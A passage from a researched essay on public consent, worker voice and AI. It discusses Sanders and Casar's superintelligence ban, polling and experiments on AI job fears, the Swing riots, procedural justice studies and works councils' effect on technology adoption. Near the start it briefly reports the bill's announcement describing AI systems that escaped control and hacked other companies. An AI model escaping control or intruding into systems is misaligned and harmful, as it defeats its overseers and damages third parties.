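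In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors argue for the bill on safety grounds and do not mention jobs. They describe AI systems that escaped control and hacked into other companies, and warn of new biological weapons. Sanders also makes an argument about consent, saying that people in America and throughout the world "must determine that future", not a handful of technology companies.

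The bill itself gives the public little say. Congress would impose the ban, the department would write the rules, and a board of experts would advise it. Under the 2025 statement, the public could eventually approve superintelligence. The bill's ban is permanent, so the public could approve it only by electing a Congress willing to repeal the law.

Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, describe both sponsors, Sanders and Casar, as leading voices on the left about mass job loss, and Casar has urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders introduced a bill in June to create a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

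Sanders had made the labour case most directly in a March 2026 bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, until Congress passed national safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) says the bill requires that AI's economic gains go to workers too, and warns of a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs. According to Gizmodo, the safeguards would include policies to prevent displacement. Safety is also a reason for the bill, as the first safeguard is that AI must be safe and effective. But a voter who wants to protect jobs and does not fear superintelligence would find more to support in this bill than in the later ban.

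The superintelligence ban could still protect some jobs by accident, because an AI system that matches people across a broad range of tasks could do a broad range of their work. Read literally, the definition might cover some systems already on sale. But a system that only settles insurance claims would remain legal unless it showed one of the warning signs.

Survival has since become Sanders's main theme. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he is building a political strategy around it. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he said in a Senate speech in early December that AI threatens job security, among other things, but his greatest concern was the future of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January 2027 with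 a Senate majority behind him. Even if that majority backed the ban, which is far from certain, President Trump could veto it.

### A union federation's complaint about OpenAI

In November 2026 the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) added OpenAI to its list of corporations that undermine democracy, according to LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*. Most of the world's large national union federations belong to the ITUC.

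The confederation keeps such a list because of concerns about labour and political power, not AI safety. When it published the 2024 edition, it said the listed companies profit from violating union and human rights, monopolising media and technology, worsening climate change and privatising public services, according to Scoop's *Corporate Underminers Of Democracy*. It also accused them of lobbying to block what voters want. Todd Brogan, its director of campaigns, said that year that such companies are democratically accountable only to organised workers, according to il manifesto global.

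This complaint is about consent, and it supports remedies other than a ban. If the problem is that nobody can hold OpenAI to account, stronger unions and limits on lobbying might fix it while the company continued to develop AI. Not all unions avoid the company, either. The American Federation of Teachers accepts money from OpenAI to train its members.

| | Reasons about work | Reasons about safety | Whose agreement it would require |
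|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A stated fear, but not a condition | Scientists must agree that it is safe | Scientists' and the public's |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | New laws must prevent displacement and share the gains | Government must review AI before release | Congress's |
| Superintelligence ban, September 2026 | None in the announcement | Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons | Congress's, then a new department's |
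| ITUC list, November 2026 | Union rights and corporate power | None in the 2024 criteria | Nobody's, since it is only a criticism |

### Whether people have already agreed

Opponents of this view can reply that the public consents to AI every day by using it. More than a billion people use AI, most of them by choice. If they stopped, AI companies would lose much of the revenue that pays for new models.

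People's use of AI is good evidence that they find it useful, but weaker evidence that they agree to its development. A person can like a chatbot that drafts her emails and still object to a system that takes her job. Some users also have little choice. A translator may use AI because her clients have halved their rates and she needs to work twice as fast. Mei and Broyde make a similar point about companies that follow European data rules worldwide. These companies comply to avoid fines and keep their European customers, which does not show that they approve of the rules. Use is also no evidence of consent from the roughly seven billion people who do not use AI.

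Elections give a better claim to consent. Trump has opposed strict limits on AI, Americans elected him, and Congress has so far declined to pass a ban. Few people vote on AI alone, but the same is true of accounting standards, and few would say those lack authority. However, only Americans vote in these elections, so the call agents in Manila had no say in choosing the government that regulates OpenAI.

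Opponents also say that no earlier technology had to win a vote, and that electricity, cars and the internet might have lost one. This is mostly right, with exceptions. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against starting up a completed nuclear power station, which never opened. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended. Both votes restricted the use of a technology in one country without stopping anyone from developing it, so they are better precedents for a public vote on deploying AI than for one on building it.

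A ban also needs justification. It would delay treatments for some patients and affect workers whose jobs depend on AI, and nobody proposes to ask these people for consent either. The electricians' union expects its members to get work building data centres, which a moratorium would stop. Casar seems to accept part of this argument, since he stresses that his bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

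### If one country refuses

The most awkward objection for Sanders and Casar is that if Americans refuse consent, development might only move to China. American workers could then face the same competition from AI, while American companies and the government would lose revenue that might have been used to compensate those workers. Trump describes AI development as a race and says that whoever wins superintelligence wins. According to Roll Call, some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one.

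Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev managed to agree on nuclear weapons. Their 1987 treaty is encouraging up to a point. It let each country inspect the other's missile bases and led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, but it collapsed in 2019. The two governments also owned the missiles and could count them, whereas private companies develop most AI, and software is much easier to copy and hide. Inspectors might begin with large data centres, which are easier to find than software.

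The bill would make such agreements American policy and use export controls to support them. Some AI companies' leaders have also shown interest. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar position on slowing down. These statements commit them to little until somebody organises a pause, but they suggest that some developers are racing partly because they expect others to.

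### What could count as public consent

Americans have already voted on one part of AI development. In November 2026 they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella. These votes gave people a real chance to refuse, but it is hard to know what they were refusing. Someone can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill or the noise and have no opinion about superintelligence.

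A more convincing procedure would begin with a specific proposal, such as letting a company train a system above a stated level of ability, and an account of what would happen to the people the system displaced. Independent evaluators would publish what they knew about the risks. A few hundred randomly chosen citizens would then question developers, workers and scientists and make a recommendation before the whole electorate voted.

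Ireland used a similar method to review its abortion law. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens studied the subject and recommended changing the constitution, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

Such a vote would come closer to meeting the conditions for consent than an opinion poll or a sales figure, because voters would have information and could refuse. But Irish voters knew roughly what legal abortion would mean, since other countries had it. Nobody can say with much confidence which jobs a new general-purpose model will take over, even once it exists. Consent to development therefore comes too early to be well informed, while workers asked later, when AI reaches their workplace, can know fairly well what they are agreeing to. Holding another vote before each big increase in ability would help, but the Irish process took about a year and a half, and AI companies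 release new models every few months.

A national vote would also leave out the rest of the world, and a global one has no obvious organiser. A treaty is the nearest substitute, but it records the agreement of governments, some of which are unelected.

The larger risk for workers is that the public would consent. White-collar employees make up only about one in eight eligible voters in America. The other voters might well approve an AI system that made insurance, legal advice and software cheaper at those employees' expense, much as the 120 handlers with safe jobs could outvote the other 80.

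## Does being denied a say turn people against AI politically?

People who want workers to have a say in decisions about AI often warn that employers who shut workers out will provoke a political backlash. For this to be true, people have to feel threatened by AI, want policies that deal with the threat, and do something to get them, such as voting, signing petitions or striking. Being denied a say must also make them angrier than the threat to jobs would on its own.

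That last condition matters most for the argument about consent. If people object only to losing work, a government could calm them with generous compensation and leave the decisions to employers. There is good evidence that people worry about AI and want policies on it, mixed evidence that they act on these views, and very little evidence about how much being denied a say adds to their opposition.

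### The Luddites and the Swing riots

From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke into workshops at night, smashed machines and sent threatening letters signed by an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they mostly attacked stocking frames, which knitters had used for about two centuries. The knitters objected to employers who cut rates, hired people without an apprenticeship and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. They often broke those employers' frames and left neighbours' frames alone.

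These workers had few lawful ways to object. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against the machines that replaced them, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 the knitters petitioned for a bill to regulate their trade, and the House of Lords rejected it. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

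The Luddites therefore fit the claim that people without a say turn to force. But they were also losing pay, when war had disrupted trade and bread was expensive. No similar group of knitters had a say and still lost as much pay, so we can't tell how much the lack of a say contributed.

The best statistical evidence on machines and unrest comes from the Captain Swing riots, which began in August 1830. Farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Labourers burned farm property, smashed machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

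In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent in parishes without one.

Comparing riots in parishes with and without threshing machines could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less on heavy clay, and clay is unlikely to have affected anyone's politics directly. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and, from 1830, more riots, although they had not been more unruly before. They estimate that one extra machine caused more than six extra riots. That number seems too high to take literally, since the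 average parish had 0.3 riots and the records miss most machines. Still, the evidence that machines caused unrest is strong.

Comparing parishes tells us much less about consent. Farmers in every parish could buy a machine without asking their labourers, so the labourers' lack of a say cannot explain why one parish rioted and the next did not. It may still have contributed to all the riots.

One result suggests that lost income was the main grievance. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns. Labourers there had no more say over threshing machines than labourers elsewhere, but could find other work more easily. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land. Parliament usually allowed enclosure if the owners of most of the land agreed, without asking the labourers who grazed a cow on it. Those labourers had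 lost both income and any say over the land, so either grievance could explain the stronger link.

There were other problems in 1830 too, including a poor harvest. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire when he spoke to the American Economic Association. He said someone will always start trouble, so the question is what conditions allowed it to spread.

### Other people's jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and about a quarter expected an increase. Given three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, fewer than a quarter picked the correct one.

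People seem to worry much less about their own jobs. For *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked more than 9,000 workers in nine countries how automation and new technology affected their work. In eight of the countries, more workers thought the effect on their job security was good than bad. In the United States, more thought it was bad, by five percentage points.

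An experiment also found that reading that machines would replace laid-off workers made people more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupation. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others read no explanation for the layoffs.

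Even using AI does not necessarily make people fear for their jobs. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks: improving an email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The people who used it were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs, and were five to eight percentage points more likely to think AI would benefit people like them and do more good than harm.

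AI systems have improved a lot since these surveys, so more workers may now fear for their own jobs. Americans' fears may also be starting to divide along party lines. In Gallup's surveys of American workers, Bloom and Makridis (*The Politics of AI*, 2026) found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in perceived displacement risk through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. Democrats also use AI at work more often, but that difference disappears once Bloom and Makridis account for education.

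### What people want governments to do

A person who feels safe can still want the government to protect others. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. It did not vary significantly with occupation or political ideology, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from the workers most at risk.

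Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory schemes. People generally preferred schemes that put safety ahead of innovation. They preferred government to private control of AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. None of the schemes gave control to workers or unions.

In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, 64 per cent of people who had not read any political message said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. Everyone else read one of three invented political statements. The optimistic one promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

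| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Were willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

*Changes in percentage points, compared with people who read no statement.*

The pessimistic statement made people want intervention but gave them little idea of what kind. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of these people about two months later, they found no lasting effect on policy views.

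Other experiments have had mixed results on whether the threat of automation changes what people want from government. Ladreit found that people who read that machines had caused layoffs were no more supportive of retraining, financial help for workers, or taxing and regulating firms than people who read about unexplained layoffs. But about three-quarters of the second group already supported retraining and financial help, which left limited room for support to rise. Because both groups read about layoffs, the result does not show that people were indifferent to them.

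Experiments had more effect when they tied the threat to people's own work. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In another experiment, with about 4,300 American workers, some learned how likely their occupation was to disappear. This changed how much tax and government support they wanted, and made them more likely to say they would join a union.

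In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) showed people news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar work. On average, the news changed views on regulation only modestly, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Someone who does not know what a language model can do may not realise that news about paralegals' work could also apply to her own.

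In experiments by Melanie Arntz and colleagues, people worried less, on average, after reading research that found automation had no net effect on employment. But the information sometimes moved their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before.

The results for the British ChatGPT users are harder to reconcile with those for the workers who watched the videos. The ChatGPT users became less likely to want the government to limit AI but more supportive of government training, and they described themselves as more left-wing. Haslberger and colleagues think that people who expected to benefit from AI still wanted to help those who would not.

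The experiments differed in too many ways to show whether control explains their different results. The British participants used the tool themselves and could ignore its suggestions, while the others watched it do their job. But the experiments also differed in country, date and method, and all the British participants had already chosen to open a ChatGPT account. An experiment could test the effect of control by giving everyone the same tool and letting only some of them decide how to use it.

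### From opinions to action

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act, by offering everyone a choice of three Change.org petitions, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Among people who had not read a statement, 45 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent of the whole sample did. Inconvenience explains part of the drop, because the link came at the end of a long survey. About half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one, so the signers were not mainly opponents of AI.

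The petitions may have attracted few people because AI was not yet a major political issue. Battiston and colleagues finished their main survey just before the 2024 presidential election. Since then, unions in California have made AI laws a condition of their political support, and Americans have voted for nearly every proposed restriction on data centres. Battiston and colleagues' finding that political messages about AI do not mobilise people may already be out of date.

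Some evidence suggests that automation makes people withdraw from politics. Economists who compared American counties between 2000 and 2016 found that one extra industrial robot per thousand workers reduced turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 percentage points. Competition from Chinese imports did not reduce participation, although it also eliminated jobs.

People may also blame something other than automation. In Ladreit's experiment, people who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them in the past were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration, but only if the article they read gave no reason for the layoffs. The difference disappeared if the article said machines were replacing the workers. Automation may therefore lead people to support policies that have nothing to do with machines, which a poll about AI would miss.

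Candidates may also struggle to benefit from the issue. Borwein and colleagues (2024), whose work Battiston and colleagues discuss, found that offshoring increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers in a way that automation and AI did not. When a factory moves to Mexico, voters can easily see whom to blame and how to respond, but many people think a firm is entitled to buy a machine.

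Organised workers, such as those who went on strike at Hyundai, can protest more easily. A union member needs only to vote in a ballot or turn up on the right day, while someone who answers a survey alone would have to find others who agree and work out what to ask for. This makes the backlash hard to measure, because the workers with the least say are often also the least able to protest, and their silence does not necessarily mean they accept the decision.

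### What workers say about having a say

Workers say in polls that they want to be told about their employers' use of AI and to have a say in it. In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, an April 2026 survey of 1,588 workers, 94 per cent thought workers should know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7 per cent of employed respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, and 70 per cent said it had not. More than 72 per cent supported transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers, and Democrats and Republicans differed by only three to six percentage points.

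The federation commissioned the poll with David Binder Research to measure support for its own programme on AI. Most people will agree that workers deserve a voice if the question mentions no drawback, such as a delay or a smaller pay rise. The 70 per cent also presumably includes people whose employers don't use AI to monitor anyone and so have nothing to disclose.

These questions cannot show whether keeping workers uninformed turns them against AI politically. A pollster could compare the votes of people whose employers did and did not disclose monitoring, but 7 per cent of 1,588 is at most about 111 people, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Any difference could also have another cause, because employers that disclose monitoring probably treat their staff better in other ways too.

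A survey that makes people choose between good things is more informative than one that asks whether each is good. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace* (Lünich, Keller and colleagues, 2026) asked about 2,800 German employees in May 2026 to choose between AI systems that differed in several ways. The freedom to use a system at their own discretion influenced their choices most, more than the quality of the system's work or whether the employer monitored its use. Employees clearly rejected mandatory use.

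This is good evidence that employees value the freedom to refuse a tool. But a claims handler who can switch off an AI assistant has no control over a system that settles claims without her. The survey also measured which systems people preferred, not what they would do politically if they didn't get them.

### Experiments on being asked

Armstrong and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of having a say directly. In their survey, workers read about an imaginary technology that their employer was about to give them. One group read nothing more, a second read that they could give input on how best to use it, and a third read that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive.

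The promise of input did not make workers more positive about Alpha's effect on their own job. Workers promised input rated that effect an average of 0.03 points lower on a five-point scale than workers promised nothing, a difference small enough to be chance. The bonus raised ratings by 0.05 points, which is statistically significant but tiny. Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers say they designed and carried it out independently.

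Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a sentence about input may have been too weak to matter, or that many workers care more about pay and safety. Both explanations are plausible. The employer had already decided to introduce Alpha, so it was offering workers less say than they usually get in a consultation, and those who have filled in suggestion forms before may have expected little from it. The result is a good reason to doubt that a vague promise of input will win workers over, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a power to refuse. The researchers also did not ask about politics.

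Another experiment tested what happens when people work under an algorithm they did not choose. In February 2023 researchers recruited Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and about 1,500 completed the experiment. Either an algorithm or a named staff member told each worker whether she had got a better-paid task that most applicants wanted. They all then did the same work, whatever they had been told.

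Workers who got their task from the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. But when a seemingly unrelated employer surveyed them several days later, they were no more opposed than other workers to using AI in public decisions, such as where police patrol or who gets parole. Even those whom the algorithm had turned down did not become more hostile. Some workers read experts' comments about AI's benefits or dangers as part of the task. These comments did change their views, and the change lasted for days.

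So people can resent an algorithm at work without drawing a political conclusion from it. But only two dollars were at stake, and everyone could leave the website at any time. Someone fired by an algorithm after ten years in a job might well react differently.

In a 2025 survey of German managers and works council members, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that conflicts over AI typically arose where managers did not regularly involve the works council. *AI Turbo in Operation*, from heise online, also reports more mistrust in German workplaces where managers left the council out. But managers may avoid a council because relations are already bad, and the conflicts were between managers and employees, not between voters and governments.

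### Fair procedures and bad outcomes

A large body of older research gives better reasons to expect that having a say matters. The research is on *procedural justice*, or how fair people think the process is for making decisions that affect them.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and set them a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter chose the target, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some could not comment at all. The first group thought the procedure was fairest, but the second group still thought it fairer than the third group did. People seem to value being heard partly for its own sake.

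Fair treatment also seems to matter most when people get bad news. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996) and found that people's reactions depended more on the procedure when the outcome was unfavourable.

The evidence closest to the insurer's case comes from *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), for which Lind, Jerald Greenberg and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 unemployed people in Ohio. About 1 per cent of those who thought their employer had handled the dismissal very fairly sued for wrongful dismissal, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it very unfair. Suing may itself explain some of that gap, since a person who is suing has a reason to remember the dismissal as unfair. Even so, the gap suggests that two people can lose similar jobs and respond very differently.

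A good procedure cannot always make up for a bad result. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which online workers learned whether an algorithm had given them a valuable qualification. The researchers varied the result, how the developers had built the algorithm, and whether it made more errors for some groups than others. Workers judged the algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and the result affected their judgment more than bias did.

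Asking people for their opinion and then ignoring it could be worse than not asking. The psychologist Robert Folger found in 1977 that when unfair treatment continued, people who could voice an opinion were sometimes more dissatisfied than people who could not. If this applies to AI, an employer that consults its staff after signing a contract for an AI system might face more opposition than one that never consults them.

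These studies make it plausible that the insurer's 80 displaced handlers would be angrier if nobody had consulted them. They do not show that the handlers would turn against AI in general or vote differently. A handler could sue the insurer without blaming AI as a technology or supporting a ban on it.

### A say at work and interest in politics

People who have a say at work may become more active in politics. The political theorist Carole Pateman argued in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) that workers who help run their workplace learn to expect influence elsewhere.

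In *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, Wu and Paluck (2020) tested this idea with 1,752 workers in 65 groups at a Chinese factory. They randomly assigned some groups to hold a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks, in which the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed problems, ideas and goals. The other groups held their usual meetings while a researcher observed.

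A month after the meetings ended, workers in the discussion groups were less deferential to authority and saw more conflict between managers and workers in Chinese society. Their interest in taking part in politics averaged 4.06 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.80 in the other groups. In a smaller experiment with 172 staff at an American university, similar meetings also made people less deferential.

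The meetings had nothing to do with AI, and the effect was small, at a quarter of a point on a questionnaire. Still, the result suggests that the warning about a backlash may be wrong to assume that workers who resent AI will act on it politically. Workers without a say might resent AI more but do less about it, which would fit the lower turnout in American counties with more robots. Having a say might make workers less hostile to AI but also more confident about demanding things from politicians, so an employer that consulted its staff only to keep them out of politics might not succeed.

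### An experiment that would isolate consent

None of these experiments measures what people do politically when workers' agreement to an AI system varies but its effect on jobs stays the same. Researchers studying German works councils for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project describe the role of worker voice in new technology as "largely unstudied".

Some existing study designs come close to testing this. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Determinants of AI Adoption among Workers and Firms*, registered an experiment in which 8,000 German workers would choose between hypothetical AI applications. The applications would differ in features such as whether the employer or an employee started the project. This could show whether workers prefer tools that their colleagues asked for, but not whether they would vote or protest against tools that their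 employer introduced.

Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge workplaces that were identical except for their safety systems. The same method would work for studying consent. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), measured how fair people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States considered a firm's decision to automate. They varied what people knew about the costs and benefits, but researchers could instead vary whether the firm had asked its workers.

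Suppose researchers wrote several versions of the story about the insurer with 200 claims handlers. In half of them, 80 handlers lose their jobs, all with the same severance pay, and in the other half everyone keeps their job. Within each half, the insurer either installs the system without telling anyone, consults the handlers and explains its decision, or installs it only after the handlers vote to accept it. The system and its effects on pay and workload are the same in every version.

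If readers were angrier when the insurer consulted nobody, even though everyone kept their job, the lack of a say would be the cause. The researchers could also see whether consent through a vote made the loss of 80 jobs more acceptable.

The stories would have to state what happened to the handlers. Otherwise, readers might assume that an insurer that holds a vote also treats people better, and react to that instead of to the vote. Something like this may have happened in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. Workers who read about the bonus became more confident that their jobs were secure, although nobody had told them anything about job security.

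The researchers should measure behavior as well as opinions. They could offer people a real petition, a chance to give part of their fee to a campaign for or against AI, or a link to a union, and survey them again some months later.

If 45 per cent of readers would normally be willing to sign a petition, as in the survey by Battiston and colleagues, an experiment like this would need about 4,300 people in each of its two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of three percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a three-point difference in the effect of consent when jobs are at stake and when they are not, it would need about 34,000 people in total, roughly three times as many as in Battiston and colleagues' survey.

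Stories about an imaginary insurer may not tell us how people would react to losing a say in their own job. A large company could run a more realistic test when it introduced a new AI system at 100 offices. It could choose 50 at random, consult the staff there, and use their suggestions to improve the system before giving the same version to all 100. Only the staff at those 50 offices would have had a say in it. Researchers could follow both groups to see who joined a union, signed petitions or voted.

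This would work for consultation but not for a veto. If staff at 50 offices could refuse the system, some probably would, and their offices would no longer be comparable with the rest.

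## Does giving workers a say slow AI down or help it work?

Many employers resist giving workers a say over AI because staff who can refuse a system might delay it or block it entirely. Some economic theory supports them, since employers will invest less if workers can claim a large share of the gains after the employer has paid for a system. The opposing theory is that workers who have a say will share what they know, train for the new system and push their employer towards better systems.

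Most of the evidence concerns robots and older software. It gives little reason to think consulting workers slows adoption much, and some reason to think it makes the technology more productive. There is much less evidence on generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, and hardly any on giving workers a true veto.

### The hold-up argument

The economist Paul Grout set out the first theory, the *hold-up* argument, in a 1984 article. Suppose the insurer spends $20 million building its own claims system, which saves it $32 million, leaving the same $12 million gain as before. Once the system is running, the insurer cannot get the $20 million back, and it still needs the 120 remaining handlers for the difficult claims. The handlers threaten to strike unless they get half the savings. The insurer pays them $16 million rather than lose all the savings, and ends up $4 million worse off than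 if it had built nothing. An insurer that expects this will not build the system, so the handlers will get nothing either.

A binding agreement before the insurer spends any money would solve the problem. If the handlers agreed to take half of the $12 million gain, the insurer would keep $6 million and go ahead. The argument is therefore stronger against letting workers reopen the deal later than against giving them a right to agree to the purchase beforehand.

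It is also weaker for software that a company rents. An insurer that pays by the month can cancel if its claims handlers ask for too much, although it would lose what it had spent on training staff and connecting the system to its records. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, add that workers have less bargaining power if a machine can run without them.

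Delay seems a more serious worry for AI. Two months of consultation cost the insurer $500,000 in delayed savings, so six months would cost $1.5 million, an eighth of its gain. By then the vendor might have replaced the model the two sides were discussing.

Workers' power can also speed up automation. Higher wages make machines cheaper by comparison, and an employer that fears strikes may automate to rely on fewer workers. Fast adoption in a unionized workplace therefore does not necessarily mean that workers welcomed the technology.

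### What workers can contribute

Workers without any formal say can still hold back a good tool. In a 2017 article, David Atkin and colleagues described an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They gave some factories a cutting tool that wasted less material, but few used it. The cutters were paid a fixed sum per piece and the tool slowed them down at first, so they misled the owners about its value. The researchers then offered workers in some factories about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the tool, and adoption rose. The experiment involved few factories, but it suggests that an employer may need to share the gains to find out whether a tool works.

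Representation may also change which systems an employer buys. An employer that ignores displaced workers' losses will buy any system that pays for itself. If the insurer had to cover the 80 handlers' $7.2 million in losses, it would buy only a system that saved more than that. It would reject what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which displace many people for a small saving.

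Jobs themselves may change too. Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2021), in *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance*, built a model in which workplaces tend to end up either with employee representatives and jobs that are hard to automate, or with no representatives and jobs that are easier to automate.

### Whether representation slows adoption

Several surveys compare workplaces with and without employee representatives. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) used managers' ratings of their own equipment at 3,529 German workplaces. Belloc, Burdin and Landini used data on more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union. *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils* (Stettes) analysed a survey by the employer-funded German Economic Institute. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) studied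 AI in the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

| Survey | Place and date | Technology | Workplaces with representatives, compared with those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genz and colleagues | Germany, 2016 | Digital equipment | 0.3 points lower on a ten-point scale |
| Belloc and colleagues | European Union, 2019 | Robots | 1.4 percentage points more likely to use them |
| Belloc and colleagues | European Union, 2019 | Data analysis tools | 3.8 percentage points more likely to use them |
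| Stettes | Germany, 2022 | Number of digital technologies | No significant difference |
| Gasparro and Wiemann | Baden-Württemberg, published 2026 | AI, including generative AI | More likely to use it |

These are all correlations, and the differences that are quantified are small. They are hard to interpret mainly because large workplaces adopt more technology and are also more likely to have a works council. In 2016 only 9 per cent of eligible German workplaces had a council, but most large ones did. Genz and colleagues adjusted for size and many other characteristics, but still declined to draw causal conclusions.

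The type of work may matter more than representation. Genz and colleagues found that, among the few workplaces where every job was physically demanding, those with a council had slightly better digital equipment. Belloc and colleagues also found a stronger link between representation and robot use where more people did unpleasant, physically demanding work. Workers apparently object less to machines that do heavy lifting. It is harder to say how this applies to claims handlers, who might welcome the automation of dull claims but object if it eliminated their jobs.

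Two other studies offer stronger evidence of cause and effect. The first, by Belloc and colleagues, uses an Italian rule that lets workers set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. It compares firms just above and just below that size, which should otherwise be much alike. The right to representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by six percentage points and had no significant effect on investment in robots. Firms above the threshold also did more training and changed their production processes more often, with no change in hiring or departures. The results depend somewhat on the statistical method, and they describe very small firms in the years before ChatGPT.

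The other study tested the hold-up argument more directly. German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform abolished this duty for certain firms incorporated after August 1994, but older firms had to keep their worker directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared firms incorporated before and after that date. The firms with worker directors had 40 to 50 per cent more long-term capital, whereas they should have invested less if the hold-up argument were right.

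That is strong evidence against the idea that any power for workers scares off investment. But the worker directors were in a minority, and Jäger and colleagues found that they had no effect on wages or on labour's share of the firm's income. Investors had nothing to fear from directors who took none of the gains, but they might invest less if a union could take half.

### Managers who hold AI back

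Managers, as well as workers, can slow AI down. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 American and British managers (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). Each manager watched a two-minute video about research on AI's productivity benefits, research on its potential to displace workers, or general facts about AI companies.

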